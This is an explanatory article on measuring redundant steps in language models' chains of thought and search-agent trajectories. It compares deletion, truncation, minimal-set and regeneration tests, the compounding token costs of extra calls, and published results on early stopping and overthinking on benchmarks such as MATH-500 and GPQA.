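# Detecting redundant steps in language models' reasoning and search

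## What a redundant step is

Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before answering a hard question, many current models write out intermediate work, such as restating the problem, trying an approach, checking a figure and switching to another approach. Researchers call all the text between the question and the answer the chain of thought. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought. OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1 made this type of model familiar. Longer reasoning has considerably raised scores in mathematics and programming. But every token takes computing time, and much of the text appears to contribute nothing to the answer.

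The same problem arises in search agents, which are language models that alternate between reasoning and search calls until they answer. On each turn, the model reads the text so far (the question, its earlier reasoning and the results of earlier calls), writes a few lines of reasoning and issues a call, usually a search query or a request for a web page. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text for the next turn. The full record of reasoning, calls and results on one task is the agent's trajectory. Because models usually choose their tokens partly at random, the same question can produce quite different trajectories. A rollout is one sampled attempt, or one sampled continuation from some point in an attempt.

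A step is one unit of such a record. In a trajectory, the natural unit is one tool call and its result. In a chain of thought, it is a segment of text, and the researcher has to decide where segments end. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, split the text at paragraph breaks and before words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore", then merged any fragment shorter than twelve words into the segment before it.

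A step is redundant if removing it leaves the outcome unchanged. There is more than one way to remove a step, and the choice can change the share of steps judged redundant in the same trajectory from a third to all of them. A claim that some percentage of a model's reasoning is redundant therefore means little unless the reader knows which removal test was used.

Training helps explain why models produce redundant steps. Developers commonly train reasoning models and agents with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A correct answer therefore receives the same reward whether the model took three steps or thirty to reach it.

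### Six calls for a two-hop question

Suppose someone asks an agent where the director of a certain film was born. The model does not know the answer from its training. One kind of page names the film's director, another kind gives the director's birthplace, and no page the agent finds does both. The agent answers correctly after six calls:

1. A search for the film returns a page that names the director.
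2. The same search in other words returns the director's name again.
3. The agent opens the director's filmography, and nothing in it bears on the answer.
4. A search for the director's biography returns the birthplace.
5. A second source gives the same birthplace.
6. A further page fails to load.

This is a multi-hop question, meaning that its answer requires facts from several documents. A hop is a step that draws a needed fact from a new document. Here the first hop goes from the film to the director, and the second goes from the director to the birthplace. People who build test sets of such questions often mark the gold evidence, which is the set of documents that suffice to derive the correct answer. In this example, the gold evidence would be the pages from calls 1 and 4.

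*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of hops a model makes with the number a question requires. It counts hops by distinct document, so three facts from one page make one hop. The model's count includes documents the question did not need, so it can exceed the required number. The paper distinguishes early irrelevance, where unneeded hops come before or among the required ones, from trailing irrelevance, where the model continues after completing the required hops. The filmography in call 3 is an example of early irrelevance.

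### Four removal tests

Four ways of removing calls from this trajectory give four different results.

| Test | Procedure | Result for the six calls |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove one call with its result, keep the other five, check the answer | Each of the six is redundant |
| Truncation | Stop after a given call and force an answer | Calls 5 and 6 are redundant |
| Minimal set | Find the smallest group of calls that still yields the answer | Two calls suffice, so four can go together |
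| Deletion with regeneration | Remove one call and let the agent carry on from that point | The answer survives, but the agent may repeat the lost search |

The deletion test is the most literal reading of the definition. In *Redundant or Necessary?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of annotated agent trajectories. They set Z = 1 for a trajectory that completes its task and Z = 0 for one that fails, and they call a step redundant if Z = 1 for the original trajectory and is still 1 after only that step is removed. By this test, all six calls in the example are redundant. Calls 1 and 2 both return the director's name, and calls 4 and 5 both return the birthplace, so the agent can lose either call in each pair. The filmography and the failed page contributed nothing. But removing all six calls together would leave the agent with no evidence.

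Hu and colleagues avoid this result by adding a rule to their annotation guidelines that is not in the formula. A call counts as a duplicate when its name, inputs and output match those of a previous call, so annotators label the later copy and keep the first. The rule is sensible, but keeping the first copy is a convention, since the formula alone would allow removing either one. The rule also would not catch call 2 in the example, because the agent reworded the query.

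To find redundant steps by truncation, Zhai and colleagues take a chain that led to a correct answer, cut it after the first step, insert the marker that ends the model's thinking phase, and have the model answer at once. They repeat this after each later step. The earliest cut that yields the correct answer is the critical point, and the share of steps after it is the redundancy ratio. In the example, the critical point is call 4, so two of the six calls come after it and the redundancy ratio is one third. Those two calls are over-search, meaning searches made once search can no longer improve the answer.

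This test counts every step before the critical point as needed, whether or not it contributed. The reworded search and the filmography are classed as needed only because they come before the birthplace. If the agent had opened the filmography last, truncation would have classed it as redundant, even though the page's contents were the same. In Yadav and colleagues' terms, truncation detects trailing irrelevance but misses early irrelevance. It shows where the agent could have stopped, which is useful for stopping agents sooner, but not which calls the answer depends on.

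This requires the minimal set, a smallest group of steps that together still yield the answer. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (Chowdhury and Manocha, 2026) defines it for chains of thought, calls it a minimal core, and notes that there may be several. The six-call trajectory has four: calls 1 and 4, calls 1 and 5, calls 2 and 4, and calls 2 and 5. Each pairs one source for the director with one source for the birthplace. The calls for the filmography and the failed page are in none of these sets.

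Finding a minimal set with certainty means trying every subset of steps. Six calls have 64 subsets, which is manageable, but thirty steps have more than a billion. Chowdhury and Manocha therefore use a greedy procedure. It tests the removal of each remaining step, removes the one that does the least harm while preserving the answer, and repeats until no single step can be removed. This takes at most about T² checks for T steps. The resulting set is irreducible, but it may not be the smallest. Suppose the agent had also found a seventh page that named the director and gave the birthplace. That page alone would be the minimal set. But the greedy procedure could remove it first, because the other pages would still support the answer. It would then finish with two calls, since it never restores a removed step.

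All three tests leave the remaining text unchanged, which is artificial. If the agent had never made call 4, it would not have gone on to look for a second source for a birthplace it had not yet found. The alternative is to remove a call and have the agent continue from that point by itself. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a version for search agents that removes single documents instead of whole calls. It takes out one of the ten documents that a search returned, gives the agent the other nine, and replays the trajectory from there with everything earlier unchanged. It repeats this for each of the ten documents at every search step.

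With regeneration, though, the agent can recover the missing information. If the experimenter removes call 4, the agent still lacks a birthplace and will most likely search for it again. The answer stays the same, so call 4 is redundant by the bare definition, even though the new trajectory is as long as the old one. If the experimenter removes call 3 instead, the agent may go straight to the biography, which saves a call. An experimenter who regenerates therefore has to record the number of calls as well as the answer, because the answer alone would not distinguish call 3 from call 4.

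Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in chains of thought in *Thought Branches*. When they removed a sentence and had the model continue from that point, the idea often reappeared later. They define resilience as the number of times they must intervene before the content stays away, and they estimate a sentence's effect from the rollouts in which its content never returns. Statements of a plan were hard to keep out and had large effects once they were gone. Two continuations from the same point can also differ through sampling alone. Macar and colleagues drew 100 rollouts per sentence.

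On the film question, their stricter procedure would remove the birthplace from every later result, whatever the source, and the agent would then fail. The agent needs the birthplace, but it can get it from either of two calls, so neither call is necessary on its own.

### Removable singly, not together

Steps that can each be removed individually cannot always be removed together. In the example, calls 4 and 5 are backups for each other, so either can be removed as long as the other is kept.

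Logic describes this with the terms "necessary" and "sufficient", which some researchers combine into a single probability for each step. Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, gives plain definitions in a setting where it is known in advance what is redundant. The models are very small, and the artificial texts consist of 32 short blocks, each holding one record, followed by a query. A block is necessary if hiding it from the model changes the answer. A set of blocks is sufficient if the model still answers correctly when it can use nothing else. When only one record matched the query, hiding it changed the answer in 98% of cases, and hiding a random other block never did. When Allchin added identical copies of that record, hiding any one copy made no difference, so no single copy was necessary even though the model needed one of them.

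The whole collection of interchangeable sufficient sets survived the copying. Models from different training runs agreed on that collection, and agreed more closely when there were more copies. It was not possible to tell from a given model's answers which copy it relied on. The tasks are far simpler than web search, but their simplicity rules out noisy questions or a poor choice of steps as the reason single deletion failed.

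In larger models working on ordinary mathematics problems, as one would expect, far more steps can be deleted one at a time than can be removed together. When Zhai and colleagues deleted single steps from correct chains, between 0% and 8.9% of the deletions changed the answer, depending on the model and the problem set. Chowdhury and Manocha removed steps jointly, and on average could take out 46% of them while keeping the original answer in 86% of cases. Both studies tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH-500. On GSM8K, 237 of 248 single deletions (96%) left the answer correct, while joint removal stopped at about 51% of the steps. On MATH-500, more than 99% of single deletions left the answer correct, while joint removal stopped at about 41%. The two groups cut their chains into steps differently,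 so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, the 96% is a very poor estimate of how much a chain can be shortened.

Chowdhury and Manocha score a step by how much the model's loss rises when that step alone is deleted, and they interpret the score as the support that only this step supplies. They note that duplicate steps may each score low even though the group supports the answer. If extra steps never do harm, any step whose deletion alone loses the answer must belong to every sufficient set, so the number of such steps is a lower limit on the size of the minimal set. In the six-call example, the lower limit is zero and the true size is two.

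The condition about harm matters because extra steps sometimes mislead. For example, an agent might find a page naming the wrong director and, two calls later, a page correcting it. The answer becomes wrong if only the correction is deleted, but stays right if both pages are deleted. Single deletion therefore overstates what the answer needs in this case, although it usually understates it.

### What an extra call costs

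The result of an unneeded call stays in the model's context, and the model processes it again on every later turn. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost of a call as compounding for this reason.

Suppose the prompt, including the question, is 1,000 tokens long and each call returns 1,500 tokens. Six calls take seven turns, one to issue each call and one to write the answer. If we ignore for now the text the model writes, it processes 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,500 on the second, and then 4,000, 5,500, 7,000, 8,500 and 10,000, for a total of 38,500. An agent that made only the two calls of a minimal set would process 1,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, or 7,500 in total, which is about a fifth of the text for a third of the calls.

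In general, n calls with a prompt of P tokens and results of R tokens come to

(n + 1)P + n(n + 1)R/2

tokens of context. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, which is why long trajectories become expensive so quickly. It also means that the first removal saves the most. Going from six calls to five saves 10,000 tokens, from three to two only 5,500.

If all results are the same length, removing any one call saves the same total number of tokens, but the saving is made up differently. To issue call 1, the model processes only the prompt, but it then processes the result on six later turns. To issue call 6, the model processes 8,500 tokens, and it processes the result only once. A page that fails to load therefore still uses tokens, because even if call 6 returned nothing, the attempt would use those 8,500 tokens.

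The assumed 1,500 tokens per result is realistic. Ye and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter agent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require long sequences of tool use. Before they trained it to use tools sparingly, the agent averaged 8.26 calls per question, with results of about 1,600 tokens per call, and processed 104,400 tokens of context per question. After training, it made 3.42 calls and processed 34,600 tokens. Calls fell by 59% and context by 67%. The gap between these reductions is smaller than in the example, partly because the remaining results were longer, at about 1,900 tokens each.

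The calculation makes two simplifications. First, it leaves out generated text, which does little harm for agents that write tersely. In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, with the full history in view on every turn. One 8-billion-parameter model took in 297,154 tokens per task and wrote 657. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took in 81,475 and wrote 13,439, so the omission is harder to defend for a model like that. Second, the calculation ignores caching. Servers often keep the computation for text they have already processed, so a repeated token takes less computation than a new one. The figures above are token counts and should not be read as prices.

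Four of the six calls in the example trajectory are unnecessary, which is close to the proportion Ye and colleagues found. They had a judge model, a language model that labels or grades another model's output, review 221 GAIA trajectories from agents of 9 and 27 billion parameters. The judge marked 68% of all calls as removable because the agent could have skipped them or merged them with a neighbouring call. In one run, the agent found the clinical trial it was looking for with its first search and fetched the page with its second call. It then made thirteen more calls, seven of them repeated searches for the same trial identifier. The 68% figure relies on the judge's labels, and nobody checked them by removing the calls and rerunning the agents.

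### Redundant, wrong, or reasonable at the time

Redundancy is a different fault from error. Suppose call 1 had returned the director of a remake with the same title, and the agent had then found that person's birthplace. The answer would be wrong, but call 1 would not be redundant, because the answer depended on it.

Annotators find it hard to separate redundancy from error in practice. Yadav and colleagues began with four labels for a model's reasoning: effective, underthinking, overthinking and faulty. Annotators could not reliably tell overthinking from reasoning that was long-winded and mistaken. The final scheme separately records how many hops the model made, whether they were correct, and whether the model dwelt on inessential details or went in circles. Agreement between annotators rose considerably. Error and repetition tend to occur together. Among the trajectories with removable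 calls that Ye and colleagues examined, 68% of those containing repeated calls ended in a wrong answer, compared with 42% of those containing calls that merely added nothing new. Stuck agents repeat themselves, so this association does not show that repetition caused the failures.

Researchers also disagree about what must stay the same when a step is removed. Zhai and colleagues measure redundancy only in chains that reached the correct answer, and Hu and colleagues only in trajectories that completed the task. Chowdhury and Manocha require the model to keep its original answer, right or wrong, so even a chain that ends in a mistake has a minimal set, made up of the steps that sustain the mistake. They also offer a stricter criterion, under which the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers must stay nearly the same. The second source for the birthplace, in call 5, does not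 change the answer, but it may well make the model more certain of it, so call 5 could count as needed under the stricter criterion.

Chowdhury and Manocha state that deleting written steps shows which text supports the answer when the model has that text in front of it, not how the model originally computed the answer. The degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer is its faithfulness, and a chain with no redundant steps can still be unfaithful. Zhai and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a model wrote a step in vain from whether it still needs the step to reach the answer. Their truncation test determines only whether the model still needs the step.

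All four removal tests rely on hindsight because they start from a finished trajectory, when it is clear which page had the birthplace. The agent did not know this when it chose its calls. Ding and colleagues judge an action only by what the agent could have known beforehand. They call it redundant if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and prepares no later step. Opening a drawer for the first time is not redundant just because the object turned out to be on the shelf, but opening it again after seeing that the object is not there is redundant. A repeated action is not always redundant. Trying a locked door a second time is redundant if the agent still has no key, but sensible if it has fetched one.

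By this standard, the agent already had the director's name when it made call 2, so that call was redundant unless the first page was of doubtful quality. Call 3 was reasonable, because a page about a director might well have mentioned a birthplace. The agent could not have foreseen that the page in call 6 would fail to load, but the agent already had the birthplace from two sources, so the page would have added little even if it had loaded.

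Call 5 is the difficult case. Observations in a simulated household are reliable, so the agent learns nothing by looking twice, but web pages can contradict one another, so it is useful to check a second source even if it turns out to agree. A deletion test cannot measure this value because it is run after the source has agreed, and checking helps in the other trajectories, where it would have exposed a mistake.

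Ye and colleagues use the term over-verification for when an agent keeps confirming a fact after it has enough evidence, and they count these calls as removable. Their own results on over-verification are mixed. They trained each of their agents to run at a frugal or a generous setting. On one question, the 27-billion-parameter agent made three calls at the frugal setting and seven at the generous one. All four extra calls were checks, and both answers were correct. Over the whole benchmark, switching from frugal to generous raised the 9-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 39.8% to 43.8%, but lowered the 27-billion-parameter agent's from 57.4% to 54.7% while adding about one call per question.

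## How early the answer is already available

In the film example, truncation showed that the agent could have stopped after its fourth call. Researchers have mostly run this test on chains of thought. On mathematics problems, they find that a model can often give the right answer after writing a small part of its full chain of thought, though how small depends a good deal on how they run the test. Lanham and colleagues used the same idea, early answering, in 2023 to study faithfulness.

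### Running the truncation test

The test cuts a finished chain after each step in turn, inserts the end-of-thinking marker and makes the model answer. If the chain has N steps and the first correct answer comes after step k*, the redundancy ratio is 1 − k*/N.

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5. The correct answer is 60, and the model wrote ten steps.

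| Last step kept | Content of that step | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restatement of the problem | 70 |
| 2 | There are 50 multiples of 2 | 70 |
| 3 | There are 20 multiples of 5 | 70 |
| 4 | Ten numbers are multiples of both, so subtract 10 | 60 |
| 5 | Perhaps "or" excludes multiples of both | 50 |
| 6 | No, "or" includes them | 60 |
| 7 to 10 | Recounts by other methods | 60 |

The first correct answer comes after step 4, so k* is 4 and the redundancy ratio is 1 − 4/10, or 60%.

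Zhai and colleagues start the model's answer with "The final answer is" and an empty answer box, and they limit the model to 64 more tokens. The limit matters because models sometimes keep reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two methods that insert the marker partway through a chain and then let the model write freely. QwQ-32B kept reasoning and later produced a second marker in 23% of cases with one method and 34% with the other. Qwen3-14B did so in under 3%. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this was rare when the inserted marker cut off less than a fifth of the chain, but it happened in about 40% of cases when the marker cut off more than nine tenths.

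*OS-Pruner* (2026) reports the same compensation after very early cuts, and *The Evolution of Thought* (Wei, Pang and colleagues) describes a general trade-off between the length of the thinking and the length of the answer. If the answer's length isn't limited, the truncation test can therefore class steps as redundant when the model has written them again in the answer.

### Results on mathematics problems

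Zhai and colleagues tested four reasoning models on 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. They sampled three chains per problem from each model, 2,520 in all, and kept the 1,880 that ended in a correct answer. The table gives the mean redundancy ratio as a percentage.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K, outside reader | MATH-500 | MATH-500, outside reader | Hardest MATH-500 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
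| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8 | 58.1 | 69.0 | 58.2 | 58.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5 | 59.7 | 91.0 | 60.2 | 84.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5 | 34.1 | 61.3 | 52.0 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6 | 33.5 | 90.9 | 31.0 | 82.6 |

On average, 61% to 93% of a chain came after the critical point. Zhai and colleagues use a theorem to attribute this pattern to rewards that ignore length. The share was lower on hard problems but was still 46% to 85% at the highest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps to reach the critical point at the lowest level and 19.0 at the highest, but its chains also grew longer, so the share after that point fell by only 13 percentage points.

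Individual chains vary much more than these averages. DeepSeek-R1 needed all 45 steps it wrote for a problem on converting between number bases, but only one of the 86 it wrote for a problem about the domain of a logarithm.

For the outside-reader columns, GPT-4o mini, a model with no thinking phase, had to answer from the same partial chains. The ratios fell to between 31% and 60%. The drop was largest for Qwen3, at nearly 60 points on both problem sets. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from text in its own style. Qwen3 may also have been able to work out much of the answer by itself, so that the partial chain mattered little. The outside reader's figure probably better reflects how much of the solution the partial chains contained, although GPT-4o mini can also solve many of these problems unaided.

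### Whether the model needed to reason at all

In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median critical point was one step, the lowest value possible because Zhai and colleagues never ask for an answer before the first step. When k* is 1, the ratio is 1 − 1/N and depends only on the number of steps in the chain. On GSM8K, QwQ-32B's chains averaged 23 steps and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's averaged 5.5, so a critical point of one would give ratios of about 96% and 82%. Part of the gap between the two models in the table therefore reflects how many steps their chains are divided into.

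A critical point of one means the forced answer is already correct after the first step, which can happen for different reasons. In the logarithm problem, the first step already worked out the domain, and the other 85 went over it again. In a problem about seating people around a table, the first of 141 steps only set up the calculation, yet the forced answer was already correct. That answer must have come from memory or from computation the model did not write down. Both problem sets draw on problems that have been public since 2021, so memory is a real possibility.

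A zero-step baseline, which makes the model answer before any reasoning, would help separate these cases. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) includes one, and the results depend heavily on the task. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, a model called VL-Rethinker scored 82.4% with no reasoning and 83.6% with its usual chain. On the competition problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3 scored 25.0% without reasoning and 58.3% with it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Qwen3 scored 37.0% without reasoning and 55.8% with it.

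Those benchmarks do not include MATH-500. The closest comparison on MATH-500 comes from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), in which a small Qwen model answered 95.7% of samples correctly with its thinking phase on and 84.5% with it off. With the thinking phase off, the model may still have worked through the problem in its reply. Many MATH-500 problems therefore probably need no long chain of reasoning, but these figures don't show what share need no written reasoning at all.

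*The Termination Circuit: How Reasoning Models Stop Thinking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another control. When the author gave the model the beginning of a reasoning chain that did not match the problem, the accuracy of forced answers fell sharply. The author concludes that correct forced answers come from the model's own reasoning. But a mismatched chain may also confuse a model that would have answered correctly from the question alone, so a control with an empty chain is still needed.

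If a model needs no written steps, its whole chain is redundant, and Zhai and colleagues' ratio slightly understates the redundancy. The remedy would then be to skip the thinking phase on easy problems, and a better rule for stopping partway would add little to that.

### Which chains and which cuts count

Zhai and colleagues' averages cover only correct chains, so they leave out the problems on which a model struggled most. On MATH-500, 261 of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 450 chains (58%) were correct. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on the full MATH-500 set, and it scored 91.6%. Zhai and colleagues capped chains at 8,192 tokens, which may well explain much of the difference. If so, the cap removed the longest chains, which might have needed more of their steps.

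Another option is to compare each forced answer with the model's own final answer, whether or not that final answer is correct. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) does this for five models and finds that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens come after the first match. These percentages are well below most of Zhai and colleagues' figures, although the models and problems also differ.

How a researcher splits the chain also affects the result. Zhai and colleagues merged fragments shorter than a set length, which they varied from 6 to 24 words. This barely changed the ratio for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, which stayed between 75.7% and 76.3%. But their main result for the same model and problem set is 69.0%, and they do not explain the difference of about seven points. Counting words instead of steps changed their ratios by less than five points. For chains of more than 30 steps, they tested about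 30 evenly spaced cuts, so they could have missed an earlier correct answer.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems. It divides each chain into blocks of about 256 tokens, includes a cut before the first block, keeps chains that ended in a wrong answer, and samples 16 answers at every cut. Across six models and four groups of benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after the earliest cut with the highest share of correct answers. Averages for individual models ranged from 41% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

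Two chains from the same model on the same question differed on this measure by an average of 20 percentage points. A fixed rule such as "stop halfway" would therefore end some chains too early and others too late.

### When the answer appears in the text

A simpler approach is to search the chain for the correct answer without forcing the model to give one. Huang and colleagues define the ratio of the first correct step as the position of the first step containing the correct answer, divided by the total number of steps. A low ratio means the answer appears early, so the redundancy ratio should be compared with one minus this ratio. In one of their examples, the model derived the answer within 500 tokens and wrote another 452 before it stopped. With three models on MATH-500, more than half of the chains continued well past the first correct answer.

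A model can often give the correct answer before its reasoning contains it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cuts reasoning chains short, forces the model to answer, and compares the accuracy of those answers with whether the remaining text already contains the correct one. On MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school math problems, many of the correct answers after early and middle cuts came when the remaining text did not yet contain the answer. *OS-Pruner*, by contrast, describes a chain in which a model reminded itself how to multiply polynomials but left the multiplication for the answer section, so the thinking phase never contained the answer.

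The appearance of a number is also a poor signal for stopping. Zhai and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains as soon as two consecutive steps finished on the same number. This cut the text by 68%, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate result before doing the final calculation.

### The commitment boundary

Checking whether a forced answer is right gives only a yes or no at each cut. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, instead track the model's confidence in its answer. They cut chains after every sentence, starting with an empty chain, and record the probability of the most likely first token of the forced answer. They call the sentence with the largest single rise in this probability the commitment boundary.

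Every chain has a largest rise, so the existence of a boundary proves little by itself. The abruptness of the rise is better evidence. In GPT-OSS-20B's chains, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On MATH-500, the model's confidence was mostly near its starting level or its final level. The model seems to reach the answer in one jump more often than gradually.

The point at which a model's answer became fixed depended more on the model than on the benchmark. It usually came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B.

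Scalena and colleagues exclude chains where the model was right without reasoning, and chains where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Early commitment in their data therefore cannot come from problems that needed no reasoning, which would otherwise be the main reason to doubt a critical point of one step. The exclusions also limit their figures to problems where written reasoning helped a great deal.

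They also corrupted numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains on AIME 2025. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed a fifth of its numbers by small amounts, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole chain and changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95%. Changing half of the numbers instead lowered these figures to 27% and 72%.

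Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without influencing it. This seems too strong, because errors after the boundary changed the answer in 28% of runs, even though the earlier reasoning was intact and still in the context. The model evidently still uses the later steps, which may leave the answer unchanged mainly because they usually agree with it. Wording is little help in finding the boundary, since sentences open with "wait" or "but" about as often after it as before. This also affects how far a reader can trust the written reasoning.

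### Stopping at the boundary

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes too much compute for everyday use. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations at the end of each sentence to predict whether the model has no answer yet, a provisional answer or its final one. They trained it on reasoning chains from MATH-500 and normally stopped generation once the probe predicted a final answer twice in a row.

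On MATH-500, the probe's stopping points would save a median of 35% of the chain for GPT-OSS-20B, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 55% for Gemma. The abstract gives the saving as up to 55% with negligible impact on performance, while the conclusion gives up to 35%. The detailed results for GPT-OSS-20B show a clearer cost:

- Stopping at the first prediction of a final answer saved 39% of tokens on MATH-500 and kept 89% of the full chain's accuracy.
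- Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% and kept 98%.
- On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the probe had not trained on, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%.

The probe still did better than cutting every chain at a fixed fraction of its length, which lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 80% to as low as 57%. The probe's most serious error is stopping before the boundary, which it did in 21% of Qwen3-14B's chains on one benchmark outside its training data.

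Huang and colleagues look for the stopping point with a search that extends several candidate reasoning chains at once and keeps those with the highest average token probability across the whole chain. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 92% accuracy this way with about 2,200 thinking tokens per problem, compared with 84% and about 3,100 under ordinary sampling. They conclude that models implicitly encode when to stop. The results may show only that models give high probability to some short, correct chains that ordinary sampling tends to miss. Finding these chains takes extra computation because the search also generates candidates that it discards.

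There is probably room for better stopping rules. Guan and colleagues used their measurements to calculate the accuracy each type of rule would reach at a given token budget if it always chose perfectly. Choosing a stopping point separately for each chain gave the highest accuracy, followed by setting a token limit for each question, and then by deciding only whether to think at all. They also tested one published method of each type, and all three fell short of the maximum for their type.

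### Right answers lost and wrong answers repaired

In the ten-step example, the forced answer was right after step 4, wrong after step 5 and right again from step 6 on. Stopping at step 4 would save 60% of the chain, while keeping every step until the answer stays right would save 40%. If the chain had ended at step 5, the model would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, which Caldarella and colleagues call harmful overthinking. They use the term verbose overthinking for the extra steps when a model continues past a correct answer and still ends with it.

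Forcing a model to answer at every line break makes it possible to compare its first correct answer with its final one. On GPQA, Qwen3 had a correct answer at some point on 77.9% of questions but finished with one on 55.8%, so it lost the answer on 22.1%. On AIME 2025, it lost the answer on 33.3% of problems. A judge model sorted 4,842 harmful chains from image-and-text benchmarks by type of error. Most errors were faulty logic or a misreading of the image, and arithmetic slips were not the most common type for any model on any benchmark.

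These figures partly reflect luck. Finding the first correct cut requires knowing the right answer, and a long chain offers many chances to match it by guessing. Five independent guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 76% of the time. Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged 125 lines, although successive forced answers are far from independent. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet they found harmful overthinking more often on free-form ones (24% against 11%). Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the free-form questions may also have been harder.

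Guan and colleagues sample 16 answers at each cut, so a single lucky guess affects the results much less. They find that accuracy at the end of the chain is on average 9.0 percentage points below its peak. The gap is 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 17.0 on GPQA.

Choosing the best point after the fact still exaggerates the loss. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of 30 cuts, so further reasoning neither helps nor harms. With 16 independent answers per cut, the best cut will have about 12 correct answers by chance, or 75%, and accuracy will appear to fall 25 points by the end of the chain. The effect is small when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, as is probably common on MATH-500, and larger when it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Some of the loss on GPQA is therefore probably noise.

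Continued reasoning also repairs errors. Qwen3's full chains on GPQA scored 18.8 points higher than its answers without reasoning, even though the chains lost some correct answers along the way. Scalena and colleagues found that many chains reached a wrong answer with fairly high confidence before they reached the final one. A rule that stopped at the first confident answer would have returned those wrong answers. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B's chains with such provisional answers were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

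Caldarella and colleagues tested a simple stopping rule on image-and-text benchmarks. Stopping each chain once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two unchanged steps reduced the length to 5.1 and accuracy to 63.2%. They also report that the five-step rule raised the share of questions on which a chain reached a correct answer and then lost it, from 10.1% to 18.4%. This increase is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures, so the fall in accuracy is the safer result. Together, the figures imply that the shortened chains reached a correct answer on 82.7% of questions and the full chains on only 76.6%, which is impossible if both cover the same chains.

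The difficulty of a problem seems to affect whether later steps are more likely to repair the answer or harm it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) examined the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed while working on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. On easy puzzles, the model often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found the correct one late.

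*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that the paper classifies as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher.

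## Deleting and replacing individual steps

Truncation can only remove the end of a chain. The other removal tests can judge a step in the middle, but each estimates something different. In the ten-step count of multiples of 2 or 5, step 4 subtracts the ten numbers the model counted twice. If an experimenter deletes step 4 and keeps the other nine steps, the recounts in steps 7 to 10 still give 60, so the test estimates only what step 4 adds to those nine. If the model instead rewrites the later steps, the old recounts disappear, and the test estimates how much step 4 changes the model's chance of success. A search for a minimal set of steps estimates how much of the text can be removed at once.

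### Deleting one step

Zhai and colleagues deleted 11,549 steps one at a time from correct chains, and only 205 deletions (1.8%) made the answer wrong. The rate varied by model and dataset. With DeepSeek-R1, none of the 698 deletions on GSM8K led to a wrong answer, but 62 of 743 (8.3%) did on MATH-500. With the other three models, 18 of 7,764 deletions (0.2%) on MATH-500 led to a wrong answer.

For three of the four models, the rate was lower on MATH-500 than on the easier GSM8K. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to longer chains, in which each step is a smaller part of the whole. Padding a chain with unnecessary steps also lowers the rate. If exactly one step is necessary, it makes up 10% of a ten-step chain but 1% of a hundred-step chain.

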